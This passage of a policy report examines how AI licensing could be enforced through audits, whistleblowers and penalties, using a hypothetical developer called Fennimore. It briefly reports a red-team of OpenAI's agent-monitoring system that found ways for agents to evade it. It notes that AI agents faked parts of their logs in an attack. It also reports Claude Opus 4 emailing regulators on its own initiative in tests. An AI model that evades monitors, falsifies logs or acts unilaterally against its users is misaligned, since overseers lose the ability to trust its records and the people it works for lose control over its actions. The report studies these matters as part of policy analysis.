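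Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic could be accused of seeking regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had made that charge against the company in October 2025, before the plan existed. Anthropic could gain from rules modelled on what it already does, and a newcomer could not match a $1 billion evaluation programme. Slowing everyone at the frontier might also protect the companies already there. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also pleaded for strict limits, but that doesn't answer the charge, since they are leading companies too.

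Whether licensing favours established developers depends on the details of the law. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt most newcomers, and limits on pace would reduce Anthropic's sales too. The more serious risk may be the kind of capture Beim found at the New York Fed, which didn't require rules written in the banks' favour. Evaluators who share an office with a developer and depend on it for their next contract have good reason to be agreeable. A public agency could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on all developers and move them regularly between companies. This would address much of the concern about capture, though Sacks would probably object to the agency.

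### An audit law that few employers followed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to choose among job applicants or staff. Employers must also post a summary of the audit online and tell candidates about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

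In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A missing audit would be easier to notice under Illinois's frontier AI law than under New York City's hiring-tool law, because Illinois covers only a handful of well-known companies. But the New York City law also sets no pass mark, a weakness Illinois could share. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.5. The employer can publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit law, although it might face a discrimination claim under other laws.

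### What records can settle

In July and August 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They had access to internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that the system had several previously unknown weaknesses.

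An auditor working only from policies and meeting minutes could have confirmed that OpenAI had a monitoring system, that staff were responsible for it and that somebody read its alerts. All of that could be true of a system that an agent can evade. The same division runs through most of what an auditor might ask about Fennimore:

| Question | What records and interviews can show | What needs a technical test |
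|---|---|---|
| Did staff run the weapons test before release? | Dated results, computing bills, the memories of those who ran it | Little, unless someone may have forged the logs |
| Would the test reveal a dangerous model? | Who designed it and what doubts they raised | Trying harder and different tests on the model |
| Are the weights safe from thieves? | Who has access and who approved it | Attempts by hired experts to break in |
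| Does monitoring catch misbehaving agents? | Whether it was running and who answered the alerts | Attempts to get past it |
| Did managers overrule the safety team? | Emails, minutes and private interviews | Nothing |

An auditor can check much of a company's conduct without better science. The Wirecard case suggests that the evidence should come from someone other than the company where possible. If Fennimore rents its chips, the auditor could ask the cloud company to confirm that a job of the right size ran on the date of the test. A developer with its own data centre has no outside supplier to confirm this, so its auditor would have to examine the machines' logs and judge whether anyone, including an AI agent, could have altered them.

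Audits do nothing about a developer that never applied for a licence, because no auditor would have been hired.

### Audited against what?

When accountants audit a listed company's cash, they check a figure that has a correct value, under accounting rules that apply to every listed company. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent of these rules. According to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised American framework for managing AI risk comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it is voluntary.

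Until legislators or regulators adopt a standard, auditors will mostly have to use the developer's own safety framework. They could accurately and usefully report that Fennimore ran every test it promised. But if Fennimore had promised only one easy test, it would get the same clean report as a developer that had promised ten hard ones and run them all. Guha and colleagues had this sort of audit in mind when they warned of "hollow" rules with malleable standards.

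Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming the ones a company has chosen. Companies would then gain less from adopting an easy framework, but two competent auditors might reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer refused a licence because of one auditor's conclusion would have reason to complain. To address this, they would have the auditor of auditors write standards and the government approve them. The auditor of auditors could write standards for conduct sooner than standards for how dangerous a model may be. The conduct standards might require dated test records, restricted access to weights and a safety chief who reports to the board.

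## Whistleblowers

When Fennimore's managers skipped the weapons test and signed a form certifying that they had run it, some of their staff knew. An auditor might discover the missing test months later, but the engineer who should have run it could report it the same day.

A whistleblower can bring about a penalty for a skipped test only if five steps succeed. She has to notice that nobody ran the test, and recognise this as a breach of the licence. She needs a way to report it without ruining her career. Investigators have to take her seriously enough to look into it. Finally, the agency needs the staff, powers and evidence to act. If each step succeeded four times in five, only about a third of such cases would end in a penalty.

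Protection from retaliation, anonymity and cash rewards mainly affect whether a Fennimore employee decides to report a skipped test. A ban on retaliation lets her sue if Fennimore fires her, though a lawsuit can take years and other companies may still avoid hiring her. Anonymity makes it harder for Fennimore to punish her, but investigators may find an anonymous source harder to question and to believe. If only four people knew about the test, the details of her report may identify her anyway. A reward compensates her for the risk and gives a lawyer a reason to help her present the evidence well. None of these measures helps if she never learns that the test was skipped or if the agency has nobody free to investigate.

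### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; *Journal of Finance*, 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and removed those that were against smaller companies, had been dismissed, or had settled for too little to suggest a serious claim. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who had first brought the fraud to light, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive who became famous for her warnings.

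Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, as many as auditors (10 per cent) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent) combined. Journalists and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13 per cent. The true figure for employees may be higher, because some journalists may have had undisclosed tips from employees.

In Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, against 14 per cent in other industries. They attribute the difference largely to money. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and the government pays for much of American health care. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million. The difference remained after they controlled for other features of the industries, although health workers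 may have other reasons to report, such as a duty to patients, that these controls don't capture. They also found that the rewards improved detection without increasing frivolous suits.

In 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Among the cases with a named employee, 82 per cent involved a claim that the company had fired the person, forced them out or significantly changed their job. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added protections for whistleblowers, but the study found no evidence that they had any effect. Its data ended only two years after the Act passed, so this is weak evidence against protection in general, but it gives legislatures some reason to doubt that a ban on retaliation will produce many tips by itself.

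### How much fraud stays hidden

Studies of exposed frauds can't show how many others went undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, its former clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for old frauds. Journalists and investors were also looking for frauds like Enron's.

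The method compares how often frauds came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors. It counts only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. It also makes two assumptions: that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Then

share of fraud normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

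Suppose investigators exposed fraud at 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients and 2 per cent of other companies. If the true rate was 6 per cent in both groups, the normal system caught one fraud in three.

The real result was also close to that, with a best estimate of 33 per cent and a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45 per cent. Dyck and colleagues combined this figure with the number of known cases and estimated that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

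Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption, which may seem doubtful given Andersen's reputation, by comparing its clients with other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. They found no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse before the collapse. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, because about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm. But if the new scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal system was catching even less than a third of all frauds.

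These companies already had auditors, a securities regulator and lawyers eager to sue them. An AI licensing agency that relied on the same institutions should therefore expect to miss many violations, although it would have far fewer companies to watch.

### The SEC's rewards

Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects. In the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, the agency made 65 individual awards totalling more than $158 million, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The year before, it made 48 awards totalling about $60 million.

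The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who explained complicated transactions, named key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. The informant received no money because the SEC had not yet collected any from the wrongdoer.

Rewards also attract many reports that someone must sort through. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. An AI agency would probably receive far fewer, but it would need staff who could distinguish a dangerous failure from a dispute between researchers.

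Companies may behave better when their employees have a reason to report them. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* describes research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee on companies that had not previously been exposed to state whistleblower laws. After Dodd-Frank, these companies' scores on a measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22 per cent. The scores are based on patterns in company accounts, so fraud itself may not have fallen by the same amount.

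A reward programme still depends on an agency that brings cases, because a whistleblower gets nothing from a case that the agency doesn't bring. The SEC brought 22 per cent fewer enforcement actions in the 2026 financial year than in the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the new total at 348 and notes that the agency's leaders reject case counts as a measure of success.

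Paying whistleblowers the same share of fines as the SEC does would achieve little under California's AI law, SB 53. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even the SEC's maximum share of 30 per cent would yield no more than $300,000. An engineer at a leading AI company might risk losing shares worth much more than that. The EU offers no reward, although its much larger fines could support a more persuasive one.

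### Ranbaxy's invented data

In 2004 Dinesh Thakur was an executive at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. The World Health Organization had found problems with data from a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs, and Thakur's boss, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to find out whether the company's own data were reliable. Thakur's team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the underlying records and concluded that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries.

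Kumar presented the findings to a committee of directors and resigned soon afterwards. Thakur left in 2005. That August he wrote to the FDA under a false name, and later sent it internal documents, including Kumar's presentation.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in February 2006, and federal agents searched the company's New Jersey offices a year later. Thakur filed a claim under the False Claims Act in 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian factories, and in 2009 it stopped reviewing applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. But it kept approving drugs from other Ranbaxy plants, and in November 2011 it let the company sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a very profitable cholesterol drug.

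In May 2013, almost eight years after Thakur's first message, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company agreed to pay $500 million, made up of $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims. Thakur received more than $48 million. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

The guilty plea covered much less than Thakur's team had found. Part of the plea concerned stability tests, which show whether a drug keeps its strength on the shelf. Ranbaxy had told the FDA that it tested samples at set intervals, months apart, but had run many of the tests within a few days of one another. Investigators could prove this by comparing the reported dates with the laboratory's records.

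Thakur learned about the fraud at Ranbaxy only because his boss had assigned him to look for it. He told the FDA after he had left the company, at first anonymously. The FDA took him seriously, and his documents gave its investigators a great deal to work with. But the case lasted eight years, and patients took Ranbaxy's drugs for years while it continued. An AI developer could release dozens of models in eight years, so an AI agency would need the power to suspend a licence on strong early evidence, before it had proved every charge.

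### Protection at AI companies

Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent, and California included it in SB 53 a few months later. The law forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who do. These employees can report to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with authority over the problem. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report.

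The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors, and perhaps also an engineer on another team who comes across a danger by chance. California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law, so the engineer could still safely report Fennimore's false form. A danger that breaks no law is harder to report. Licensing would help because each licence condition would make some risky conduct a violation that any employee could recognise and report.

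The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection across the United States. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security even when the dangers break no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, but the bill offers no rewards for reporting. Companies could not make staff sign away their rights under the bill.

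In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Informants can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which makes their tips easier to check. The EU's general whistleblower protections have applied to these reports only since August 2026. They work through member states' laws, so an employee in San Francisco could use the channel but might struggle to use the protections.

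Confidentiality agreements can deter people whom the law already protects. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking such an agreement. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the demand. American law protects people who give trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime or other violation, but this can encourage employees to report only if they know about the protection and trust it.

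In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for warning that its humanoid robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it had fired him for poor performance. SB 53 would not have covered his warning, because Figure does not meet the law's definition of a frontier developer.

The best-known disputes of 2026 under SB 53 were over OpenAI's safety reports and the Hugging Face break-in. As far as the public knows, outsiders rather than employees started these disputes. But as in the fraud study, employees may have given tips that are still not public.

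### People and sensors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It proposes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may be untrustworthy |
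| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Hard to build and secure |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate total computing, to compare with declared jobs | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
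| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Adversarial, and hard for others to verify |

Baker and colleagues intend the layers to be largely independent, so that evading one does not mean evading the rest. If power meters showed that a data centre had done more computing than its owner declared, inspectors could ask the staff what else was running. The meters would not detect a second, secret data centre, but an electrician who had worked there might report it.

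The layers that rely on people could be ready first, since they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until engineers make substantial progress, but also say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing and interviews are. A government could therefore start with the layers that rely on people, but should not assume that they are enough.

A national licensing agency has an easier task than the inspectors in this proposal. It can question Fennimore's staff under oath and protect them if they talk. Under an international agreement, the violator might be a government that can imprison its own whistleblowers.

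### When few people know

If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is 87 per cent. If only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Fennimore's managers can therefore reduce their risk of being reported by telling fewer people.

Employees who witness a violation can choose whom to tell, and they may have reasons to tell no one. Many people join an AI company because they believe in its aims, and they may think that a rule is foolish or that a rival would build something worse. Most also own shares that would lose value in a scandal. Because they share these motives, their decisions are far from independent, and even 200 witnesses may all stay silent for the same reason.

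The larger a training run is, the harder it is to involve only people who believe in the project. Electricians, chip suppliers and the cloud company's staff may all see part of it, and they have less reason to be loyal to the developer. But they may mistake it for a big customer's ordinary computing job. They would be more likely to recognise a violation if they could look up which developers held a licence.

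AI agents make secrecy easier as they take over research. If agents schedule Fennimore's tests and write up the results, perhaps only one manager will know that a test never ran. Agents leave logs, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of theirs. An agent could conceivably report a violation itself. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators and other outsiders about apparent fraud when its instructions urged it to act boldly. Relying on this would be unwise, because a model can misread a situation, and a developer planning to break the law could train its agents to keep quiet. A licence could instead require a named employee to watch each important test and sign the result, so that there is at least one human witness.

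### Turning a tip into proof

If Fennimore's engineer says the test never ran, her managers can claim that it did. The cloud company's records could help settle the dispute, as they could for an auditor. If there are test results, investigators can check which version of the model produced them by using a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. If the hash didn't match that of the released model, it would show that Fennimore had tested something other than the model it released.

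The most useful tip about an unlicensed training run would give the location of the chips, the names on the cloud accounts and the dates of the run. Investigators could then get the bills and calculate the training compute. Without those details, they might know that a run had happened but be unable to prove that it exceeded the threshold.

Tips about a model's abilities take the most technical work to check. An employee who believes that a model can help build a biological weapon should supply the exact version, the prompts and any extra software, so that government testers can try to reproduce the result. If the model is unreleased, the agency also needs the power to demand access. The employee's word may justify an investigation, but it can't show how much the model would help a novice.

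It is usually safer for the employee to tell investigators where the evidence is than to copy it. Copied model weights could be stolen, and taking files gives the company grounds to sue. The agency then has to act before anyone deletes the originals. In the Ranbaxy case, investigators could compare the company's claims with laboratory records, which American drug law requires manufacturers to keep. SB 53 has no such general rule for test results, so even an honest, well-protected employee might direct the attorney general to a file that Fennimore had already lawfully deleted.

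## Fines, prison and the chance of being caught

Suppose the engineer's tip leads investigators to prove that Fennimore skipped its weapons test. The company may still profit from the violation if the fine is smaller than what it earned by launching on time. Economists have a simple formula for how large a penalty must be to deter violations when some violators are never caught.

### How large a penalty has to be

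Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as a choice that people make by comparing what they could gain with what they risk. Suppose a company reasons this way and cares only about the average result. Let G be its gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the probability of detection, meaning the chance that someone discovers and proves the violation. The penalty deters the company if

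p × F > G, so F must be greater than G ÷ p

If violators are always caught, a penalty slightly above their gain is enough to deter them. If only one in ten is caught, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

Say that skipping the test lets Fennimore launch two months before a rival, which is worth $1 billion. The regulator has a 0.1 chance of noticing from the company's records, a 0.2 chance of learning about it from an audit and a 0.3 chance of hearing from a whistleblower. If these chances are independent, Fennimore escapes only when all three channels fail:

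p = 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496

The penalty then has to exceed $1 billion ÷ 0.496, or about $2 billion. New York's RAISE Act allows at most $1 million for a first violation. With the same chance of detection, that fine would deter only violations worth less than about $496,000. The EU's maximum of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover comes much closer, at $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

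A licence gives the regulator another penalty, which is suspension. If Fennimore earns $800 million a month from its model, a three-month suspension costs it $2.4 billion, and the legislature doesn't have to raise any fines. Suspension also prevents the company from repeating the offence during that time. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) calls this effect incapacitation and treats it separately from deterrence. But officials may hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and banks use every day, and Fennimore will take that into account.

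### Channels that fail together

The figure of 0.496 is probably too high, because the three channels are not independent. If Fennimore's managers forge a test result, they fool the official who reads the records and may also fool the auditor, who reads the same file. If they keep the secret among four people, they also reduce the chance of a tip.

Suppose half of all violations are careless and half are hidden. The three channels catch careless violations with chances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and never catch hidden ones. Each channel's average is the same as before, but the chance that at least one channel catches a violation is now 0.81 for careless violations and zero for hidden ones, or about 0.40 overall. No fine, however large, would deter managers who were confident that their violation was hidden.

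Channels can also help each other. A whistleblower might tell an auditor which file to open, and an auditor's questions might prompt a nervous employee to talk. If the channels' individual chances of catching a violation are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the combined chance could be anything from 0.3, if records and audits catch only violations that whistleblowers also report, to 0.6, if no two channels catch the same violation. The penalty needed to offset a $1 billion gain therefore ranges from about $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about a third of corporate frauds are detected, which would put the penalty near the top of that range.

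### Certainty and severity

According to the formula, a government can halve its spending on detection and make up for it by doubling the fine. This appeals to governments because raising a fine costs almost nothing, while inspectors need salaries. Becker recognised that it works only if offenders respond equally to proportional changes in the fine and in the chance of conviction. A higher chance of conviction deters people who enjoy a gamble more than a proportionally harsher sentence does.

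The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on actual offenders in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He also found much stronger evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime than that harsher punishment does, and little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. Most of this research concerns street crime and policing, and executives with legal and financial advice may weigh a large fine more carefully than a burglar weighs an extra five years in prison.

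They may also discount the fine more, since it could arrive after they have left. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty almost eight years after Dinesh Thakur first wrote to the FDA. If Fennimore's managers would want $1.10 next year in place of $1 now, a fine eight years away counts for less than half its face value. The $2 billion penalty would have to be about $4.3 billion to deter them as much. Speeding up cases would achieve the same thing without a larger fine.

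### A discount for confessing

A regulator can reduce its investigative work by giving lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this doesn't weaken deterrence if the penalty for a company that reports itself is slightly below the average penalty it would expect if it didn't.

Suppose the fine for an unreported violation is $2.4 billion and the chance of detection is still 0.496. A company that stays silent then faces an expected fine of about $1.19 billion. If the regulator fines companies only $1.1 billion when they confess, Fennimore does better to confess once it has skipped the test. It does better still to run the test, because the $1.1 billion fine is more than the $1 billion it would gain by skipping it.

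Kaplow and Shavell point out that when people report themselves, the authorities don't have to look for them, and they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. For AI, the time saved by self-reporting may be a more important advantage. If Fennimore confesses the day after release, officials can have the model tested before many people have used it.

If the discount for confessing is too large, a company can profit by skipping the test and then confessing. Fennimore would do this if confessing cost $300 million, because it would still keep $700 million. The discount also cannot replace detection. If Fennimore had a 5 per cent chance of being caught, staying silent would cost it only $120 million on average, so it would confess only if the penalty for doing so were lower. A penalty that small would not discourage it from skipping the test.

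People within a company can also have conflicting interests. The economists Angelucci and Han study whether to reduce penalties when employees report misconduct they took part in. They note that leniency schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved, while schemes for employees are rare and have no systematic way of deciding what the company should pay. At Fennimore, the manager who signed the false form might want to confess while the board wants to stay silent, or the other way round. A scheme that rewards whichever confesses first would give both a reason to confess quickly. American antitrust prosecutors have done something like this for decades by granting immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess.

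### Prison for executives

A fine can't take more than a company has. If Fennimore is worth $40 billion and has a 0.496 chance of being caught, no fine will deter it from a violation that would earn it more than about $20 billion. Some people in the industry believe that the first company to build a much more capable AI system will gain far more than that. Another problem is that shareholders pay the company's fines, while the managers who took the risk may keep their bonuses. Both problems are reasons to punish individuals.

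American food and drug law goes unusually far in holding executives personally liable. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, was convicted and fined $250 because rodents had got into food at a warehouse in Baltimore, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. Prosecutors had to prove that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so, but not that he intended it or took part in it. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

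The Park doctrine applies to drug executives too, and a first offence carries up to a year in prison. Under a similar rule for AI, prosecutors could convict Fennimore's chief executive over the skipped test without an email showing that she approved skipping it, so she would have a strong reason to check that tests were done.

Prosecutors have rarely used the doctrine against drug and device executives. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty over misleading claims about the painkiller OxyContin. They paid a total of $34.5 million and received probation. Four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, went to prison for five to nine months over unauthorised trials of a bone cement. In 2010 the FDA's commissioner told Congress that the agency planned to use such prosecutions more, but they remained uncommon. No executive faced charges over Ranbaxy's invented data.

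One likely reason is that judges and prosecutors are uneasy about imprisoning someone who may not have known about the offence. The best-known recent prison sentences under the doctrine went to two egg producers, a father and son, whose company had caused a large Salmonella outbreak in 2010. Each received three months, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, with one judge dissenting. If prosecutors carry out a threat only a few times in a decade, p is low however long the sentence is.

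The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. If they knowingly certify a false one, they face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully. The first chief executive tried on this charge was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, and several testified against Scrushy, but the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Few cases have followed, and prosecutors usually add the charge to older fraud offences that they would have to prove anyway.

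Certification may be more useful for preventing crimes than for punishing them. Chief executives who have to sign often ask the people below them to sign first, which creates a record of who vouched for what. If Fennimore's chief executive had to certify that every required test had taken place, she would probably demand a signed statement from the head of safety, who would demand one from the engineer. If a test had been skipped, each of them would have to either lie in writing or refuse to sign.

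But an executive can honestly certify only what somebody in the company knows, so certification does not help if the test was too weak to reveal a dangerous model.

### Why deterrence is not prevention

Even a well-designed set of penalties leaves some violations. Suppose ten companies hold licences, each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious violation in any year, and the authorities stop half of these violations in time. Each company then has a 2.5 per cent chance of a violation that nobody stops. If the companies behave independently,

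chance of at least one unstopped violation in a year = 1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 0.22

Over five years the chance rises to about 72 per cent. Reducing the yearly chance to 1 per cent would require the authorities to stop about 98 per cent of violations in time, or the companies to commit them about 25 times less often.

For fraud, a 22 per cent chance of being caught each year may be tolerable. Investors lose money, a court makes the company pay some of it back, and other companies see the penalty. A penalty that comes years later deters just as well if it is large enough to make up for the delay. But if the violation lets a model help someone release a dangerous virus, a later penalty does not help the victims.

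Most violations would not end in catastrophe. If one unstopped violation in a hundred did, the yearly chance of a catastrophe in this example would be about 0.25 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people would die and what society would give up by slowing AI down. People who expect the worst harms to be irreversible tend to want a regulator that can stop violations before they happen, and some want to ban the most dangerous work.

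### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

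According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a licence, called a charter, from the department to build or sell such systems. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

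Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call a corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. These penalties address the problem that a fine can't exceed a company's wealth. But if a company already faces dissolution for a lesser violation, it has less reason to avoid a more serious one. Economists call the need to reserve some punishment for worse violations marginal deterrence.

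The bill's most disputed offence concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include hacking past restrictions, deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and modifying the system's own functions. The criminal penalties cover both reckless and intentional violations.

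Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that much of this is vague. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at certain tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. A jury would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating progress, and someone could go to prison depending on its decision. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids.

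The magazine also argues that the bill is too broad. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If so, the leading companies already possess forbidden systems. This objection partly conflicts with the objection that the bill is vague, because a law that plainly covers every frontier model gives those companies fair notice. Sanders and Casar might accept such broad coverage during a pause, but a permanent ban on any system with one of the six traits would leave the new department with few frontier models to license.

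Some people who want strict regulation also object to the bill's breadth. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called for an AI agency in Senate testimony in 2023, saw a case for a temporary pause lasting several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the permanent, unilateral ban as going too far. He wrote on 3 September, when the sponsors had announced the bill but not yet released its text. Casar has since said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone would be a priority in the next Congress. A narrower bill would cover fewer systems, but it would need an even better definition of recursive self-improvement, because its scope would depend on that term.

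Prosecutors would need very different evidence to enforce the pause and the ban on precursor traits. To prove that a company broke the pause, they would have to show that it trained a system with more than 10^25 operations, which they could often do from bills and computer records. To prove that a system had a forbidden trait, they would need tests of what the model can do, and experts for the defence would dispute those tests. Because recklessness is enough, messages in which staff worried about the trait would be strong evidence. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to run tests that could prompt such messages.

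A licence can reduce the problem of vagueness. Fennimore could ask the department whether its planned coding agent would "greatly accelerate" research and get an answer before building it, so the uncertainty would lead to a delay instead of a criminal trial. The department could also replace the phrase with a test and a score, and revise both as models changed, though somebody would still have to devise the test.

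Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. He also reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. If a ban passed, people like them would be well placed to report violations.

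### A research ban without sensors

Britain has enforced a strict limit on human embryo research for more than 30 years with almost no remote detection. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, anyone who does research on a human embryo outside the body needs a licence from a national regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Working without one can mean two years in prison. Even with a licence, keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days is illegal, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

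The regulator relies on applications, records and inspections, because no satellite or power meter can detect an embryo in a dish. A committee decides whether each project is necessary and needs human embryos, and each licence names a "person responsible" for compliance. Researchers get most of their embryos from patients at fertility clinics, which also need licences and must account for the embryos they store. A scientist who wanted to work in secret would need a supplier willing to break the law, colleagues willing to keep quiet and a way to publish the results without explaining where the embryos came from.

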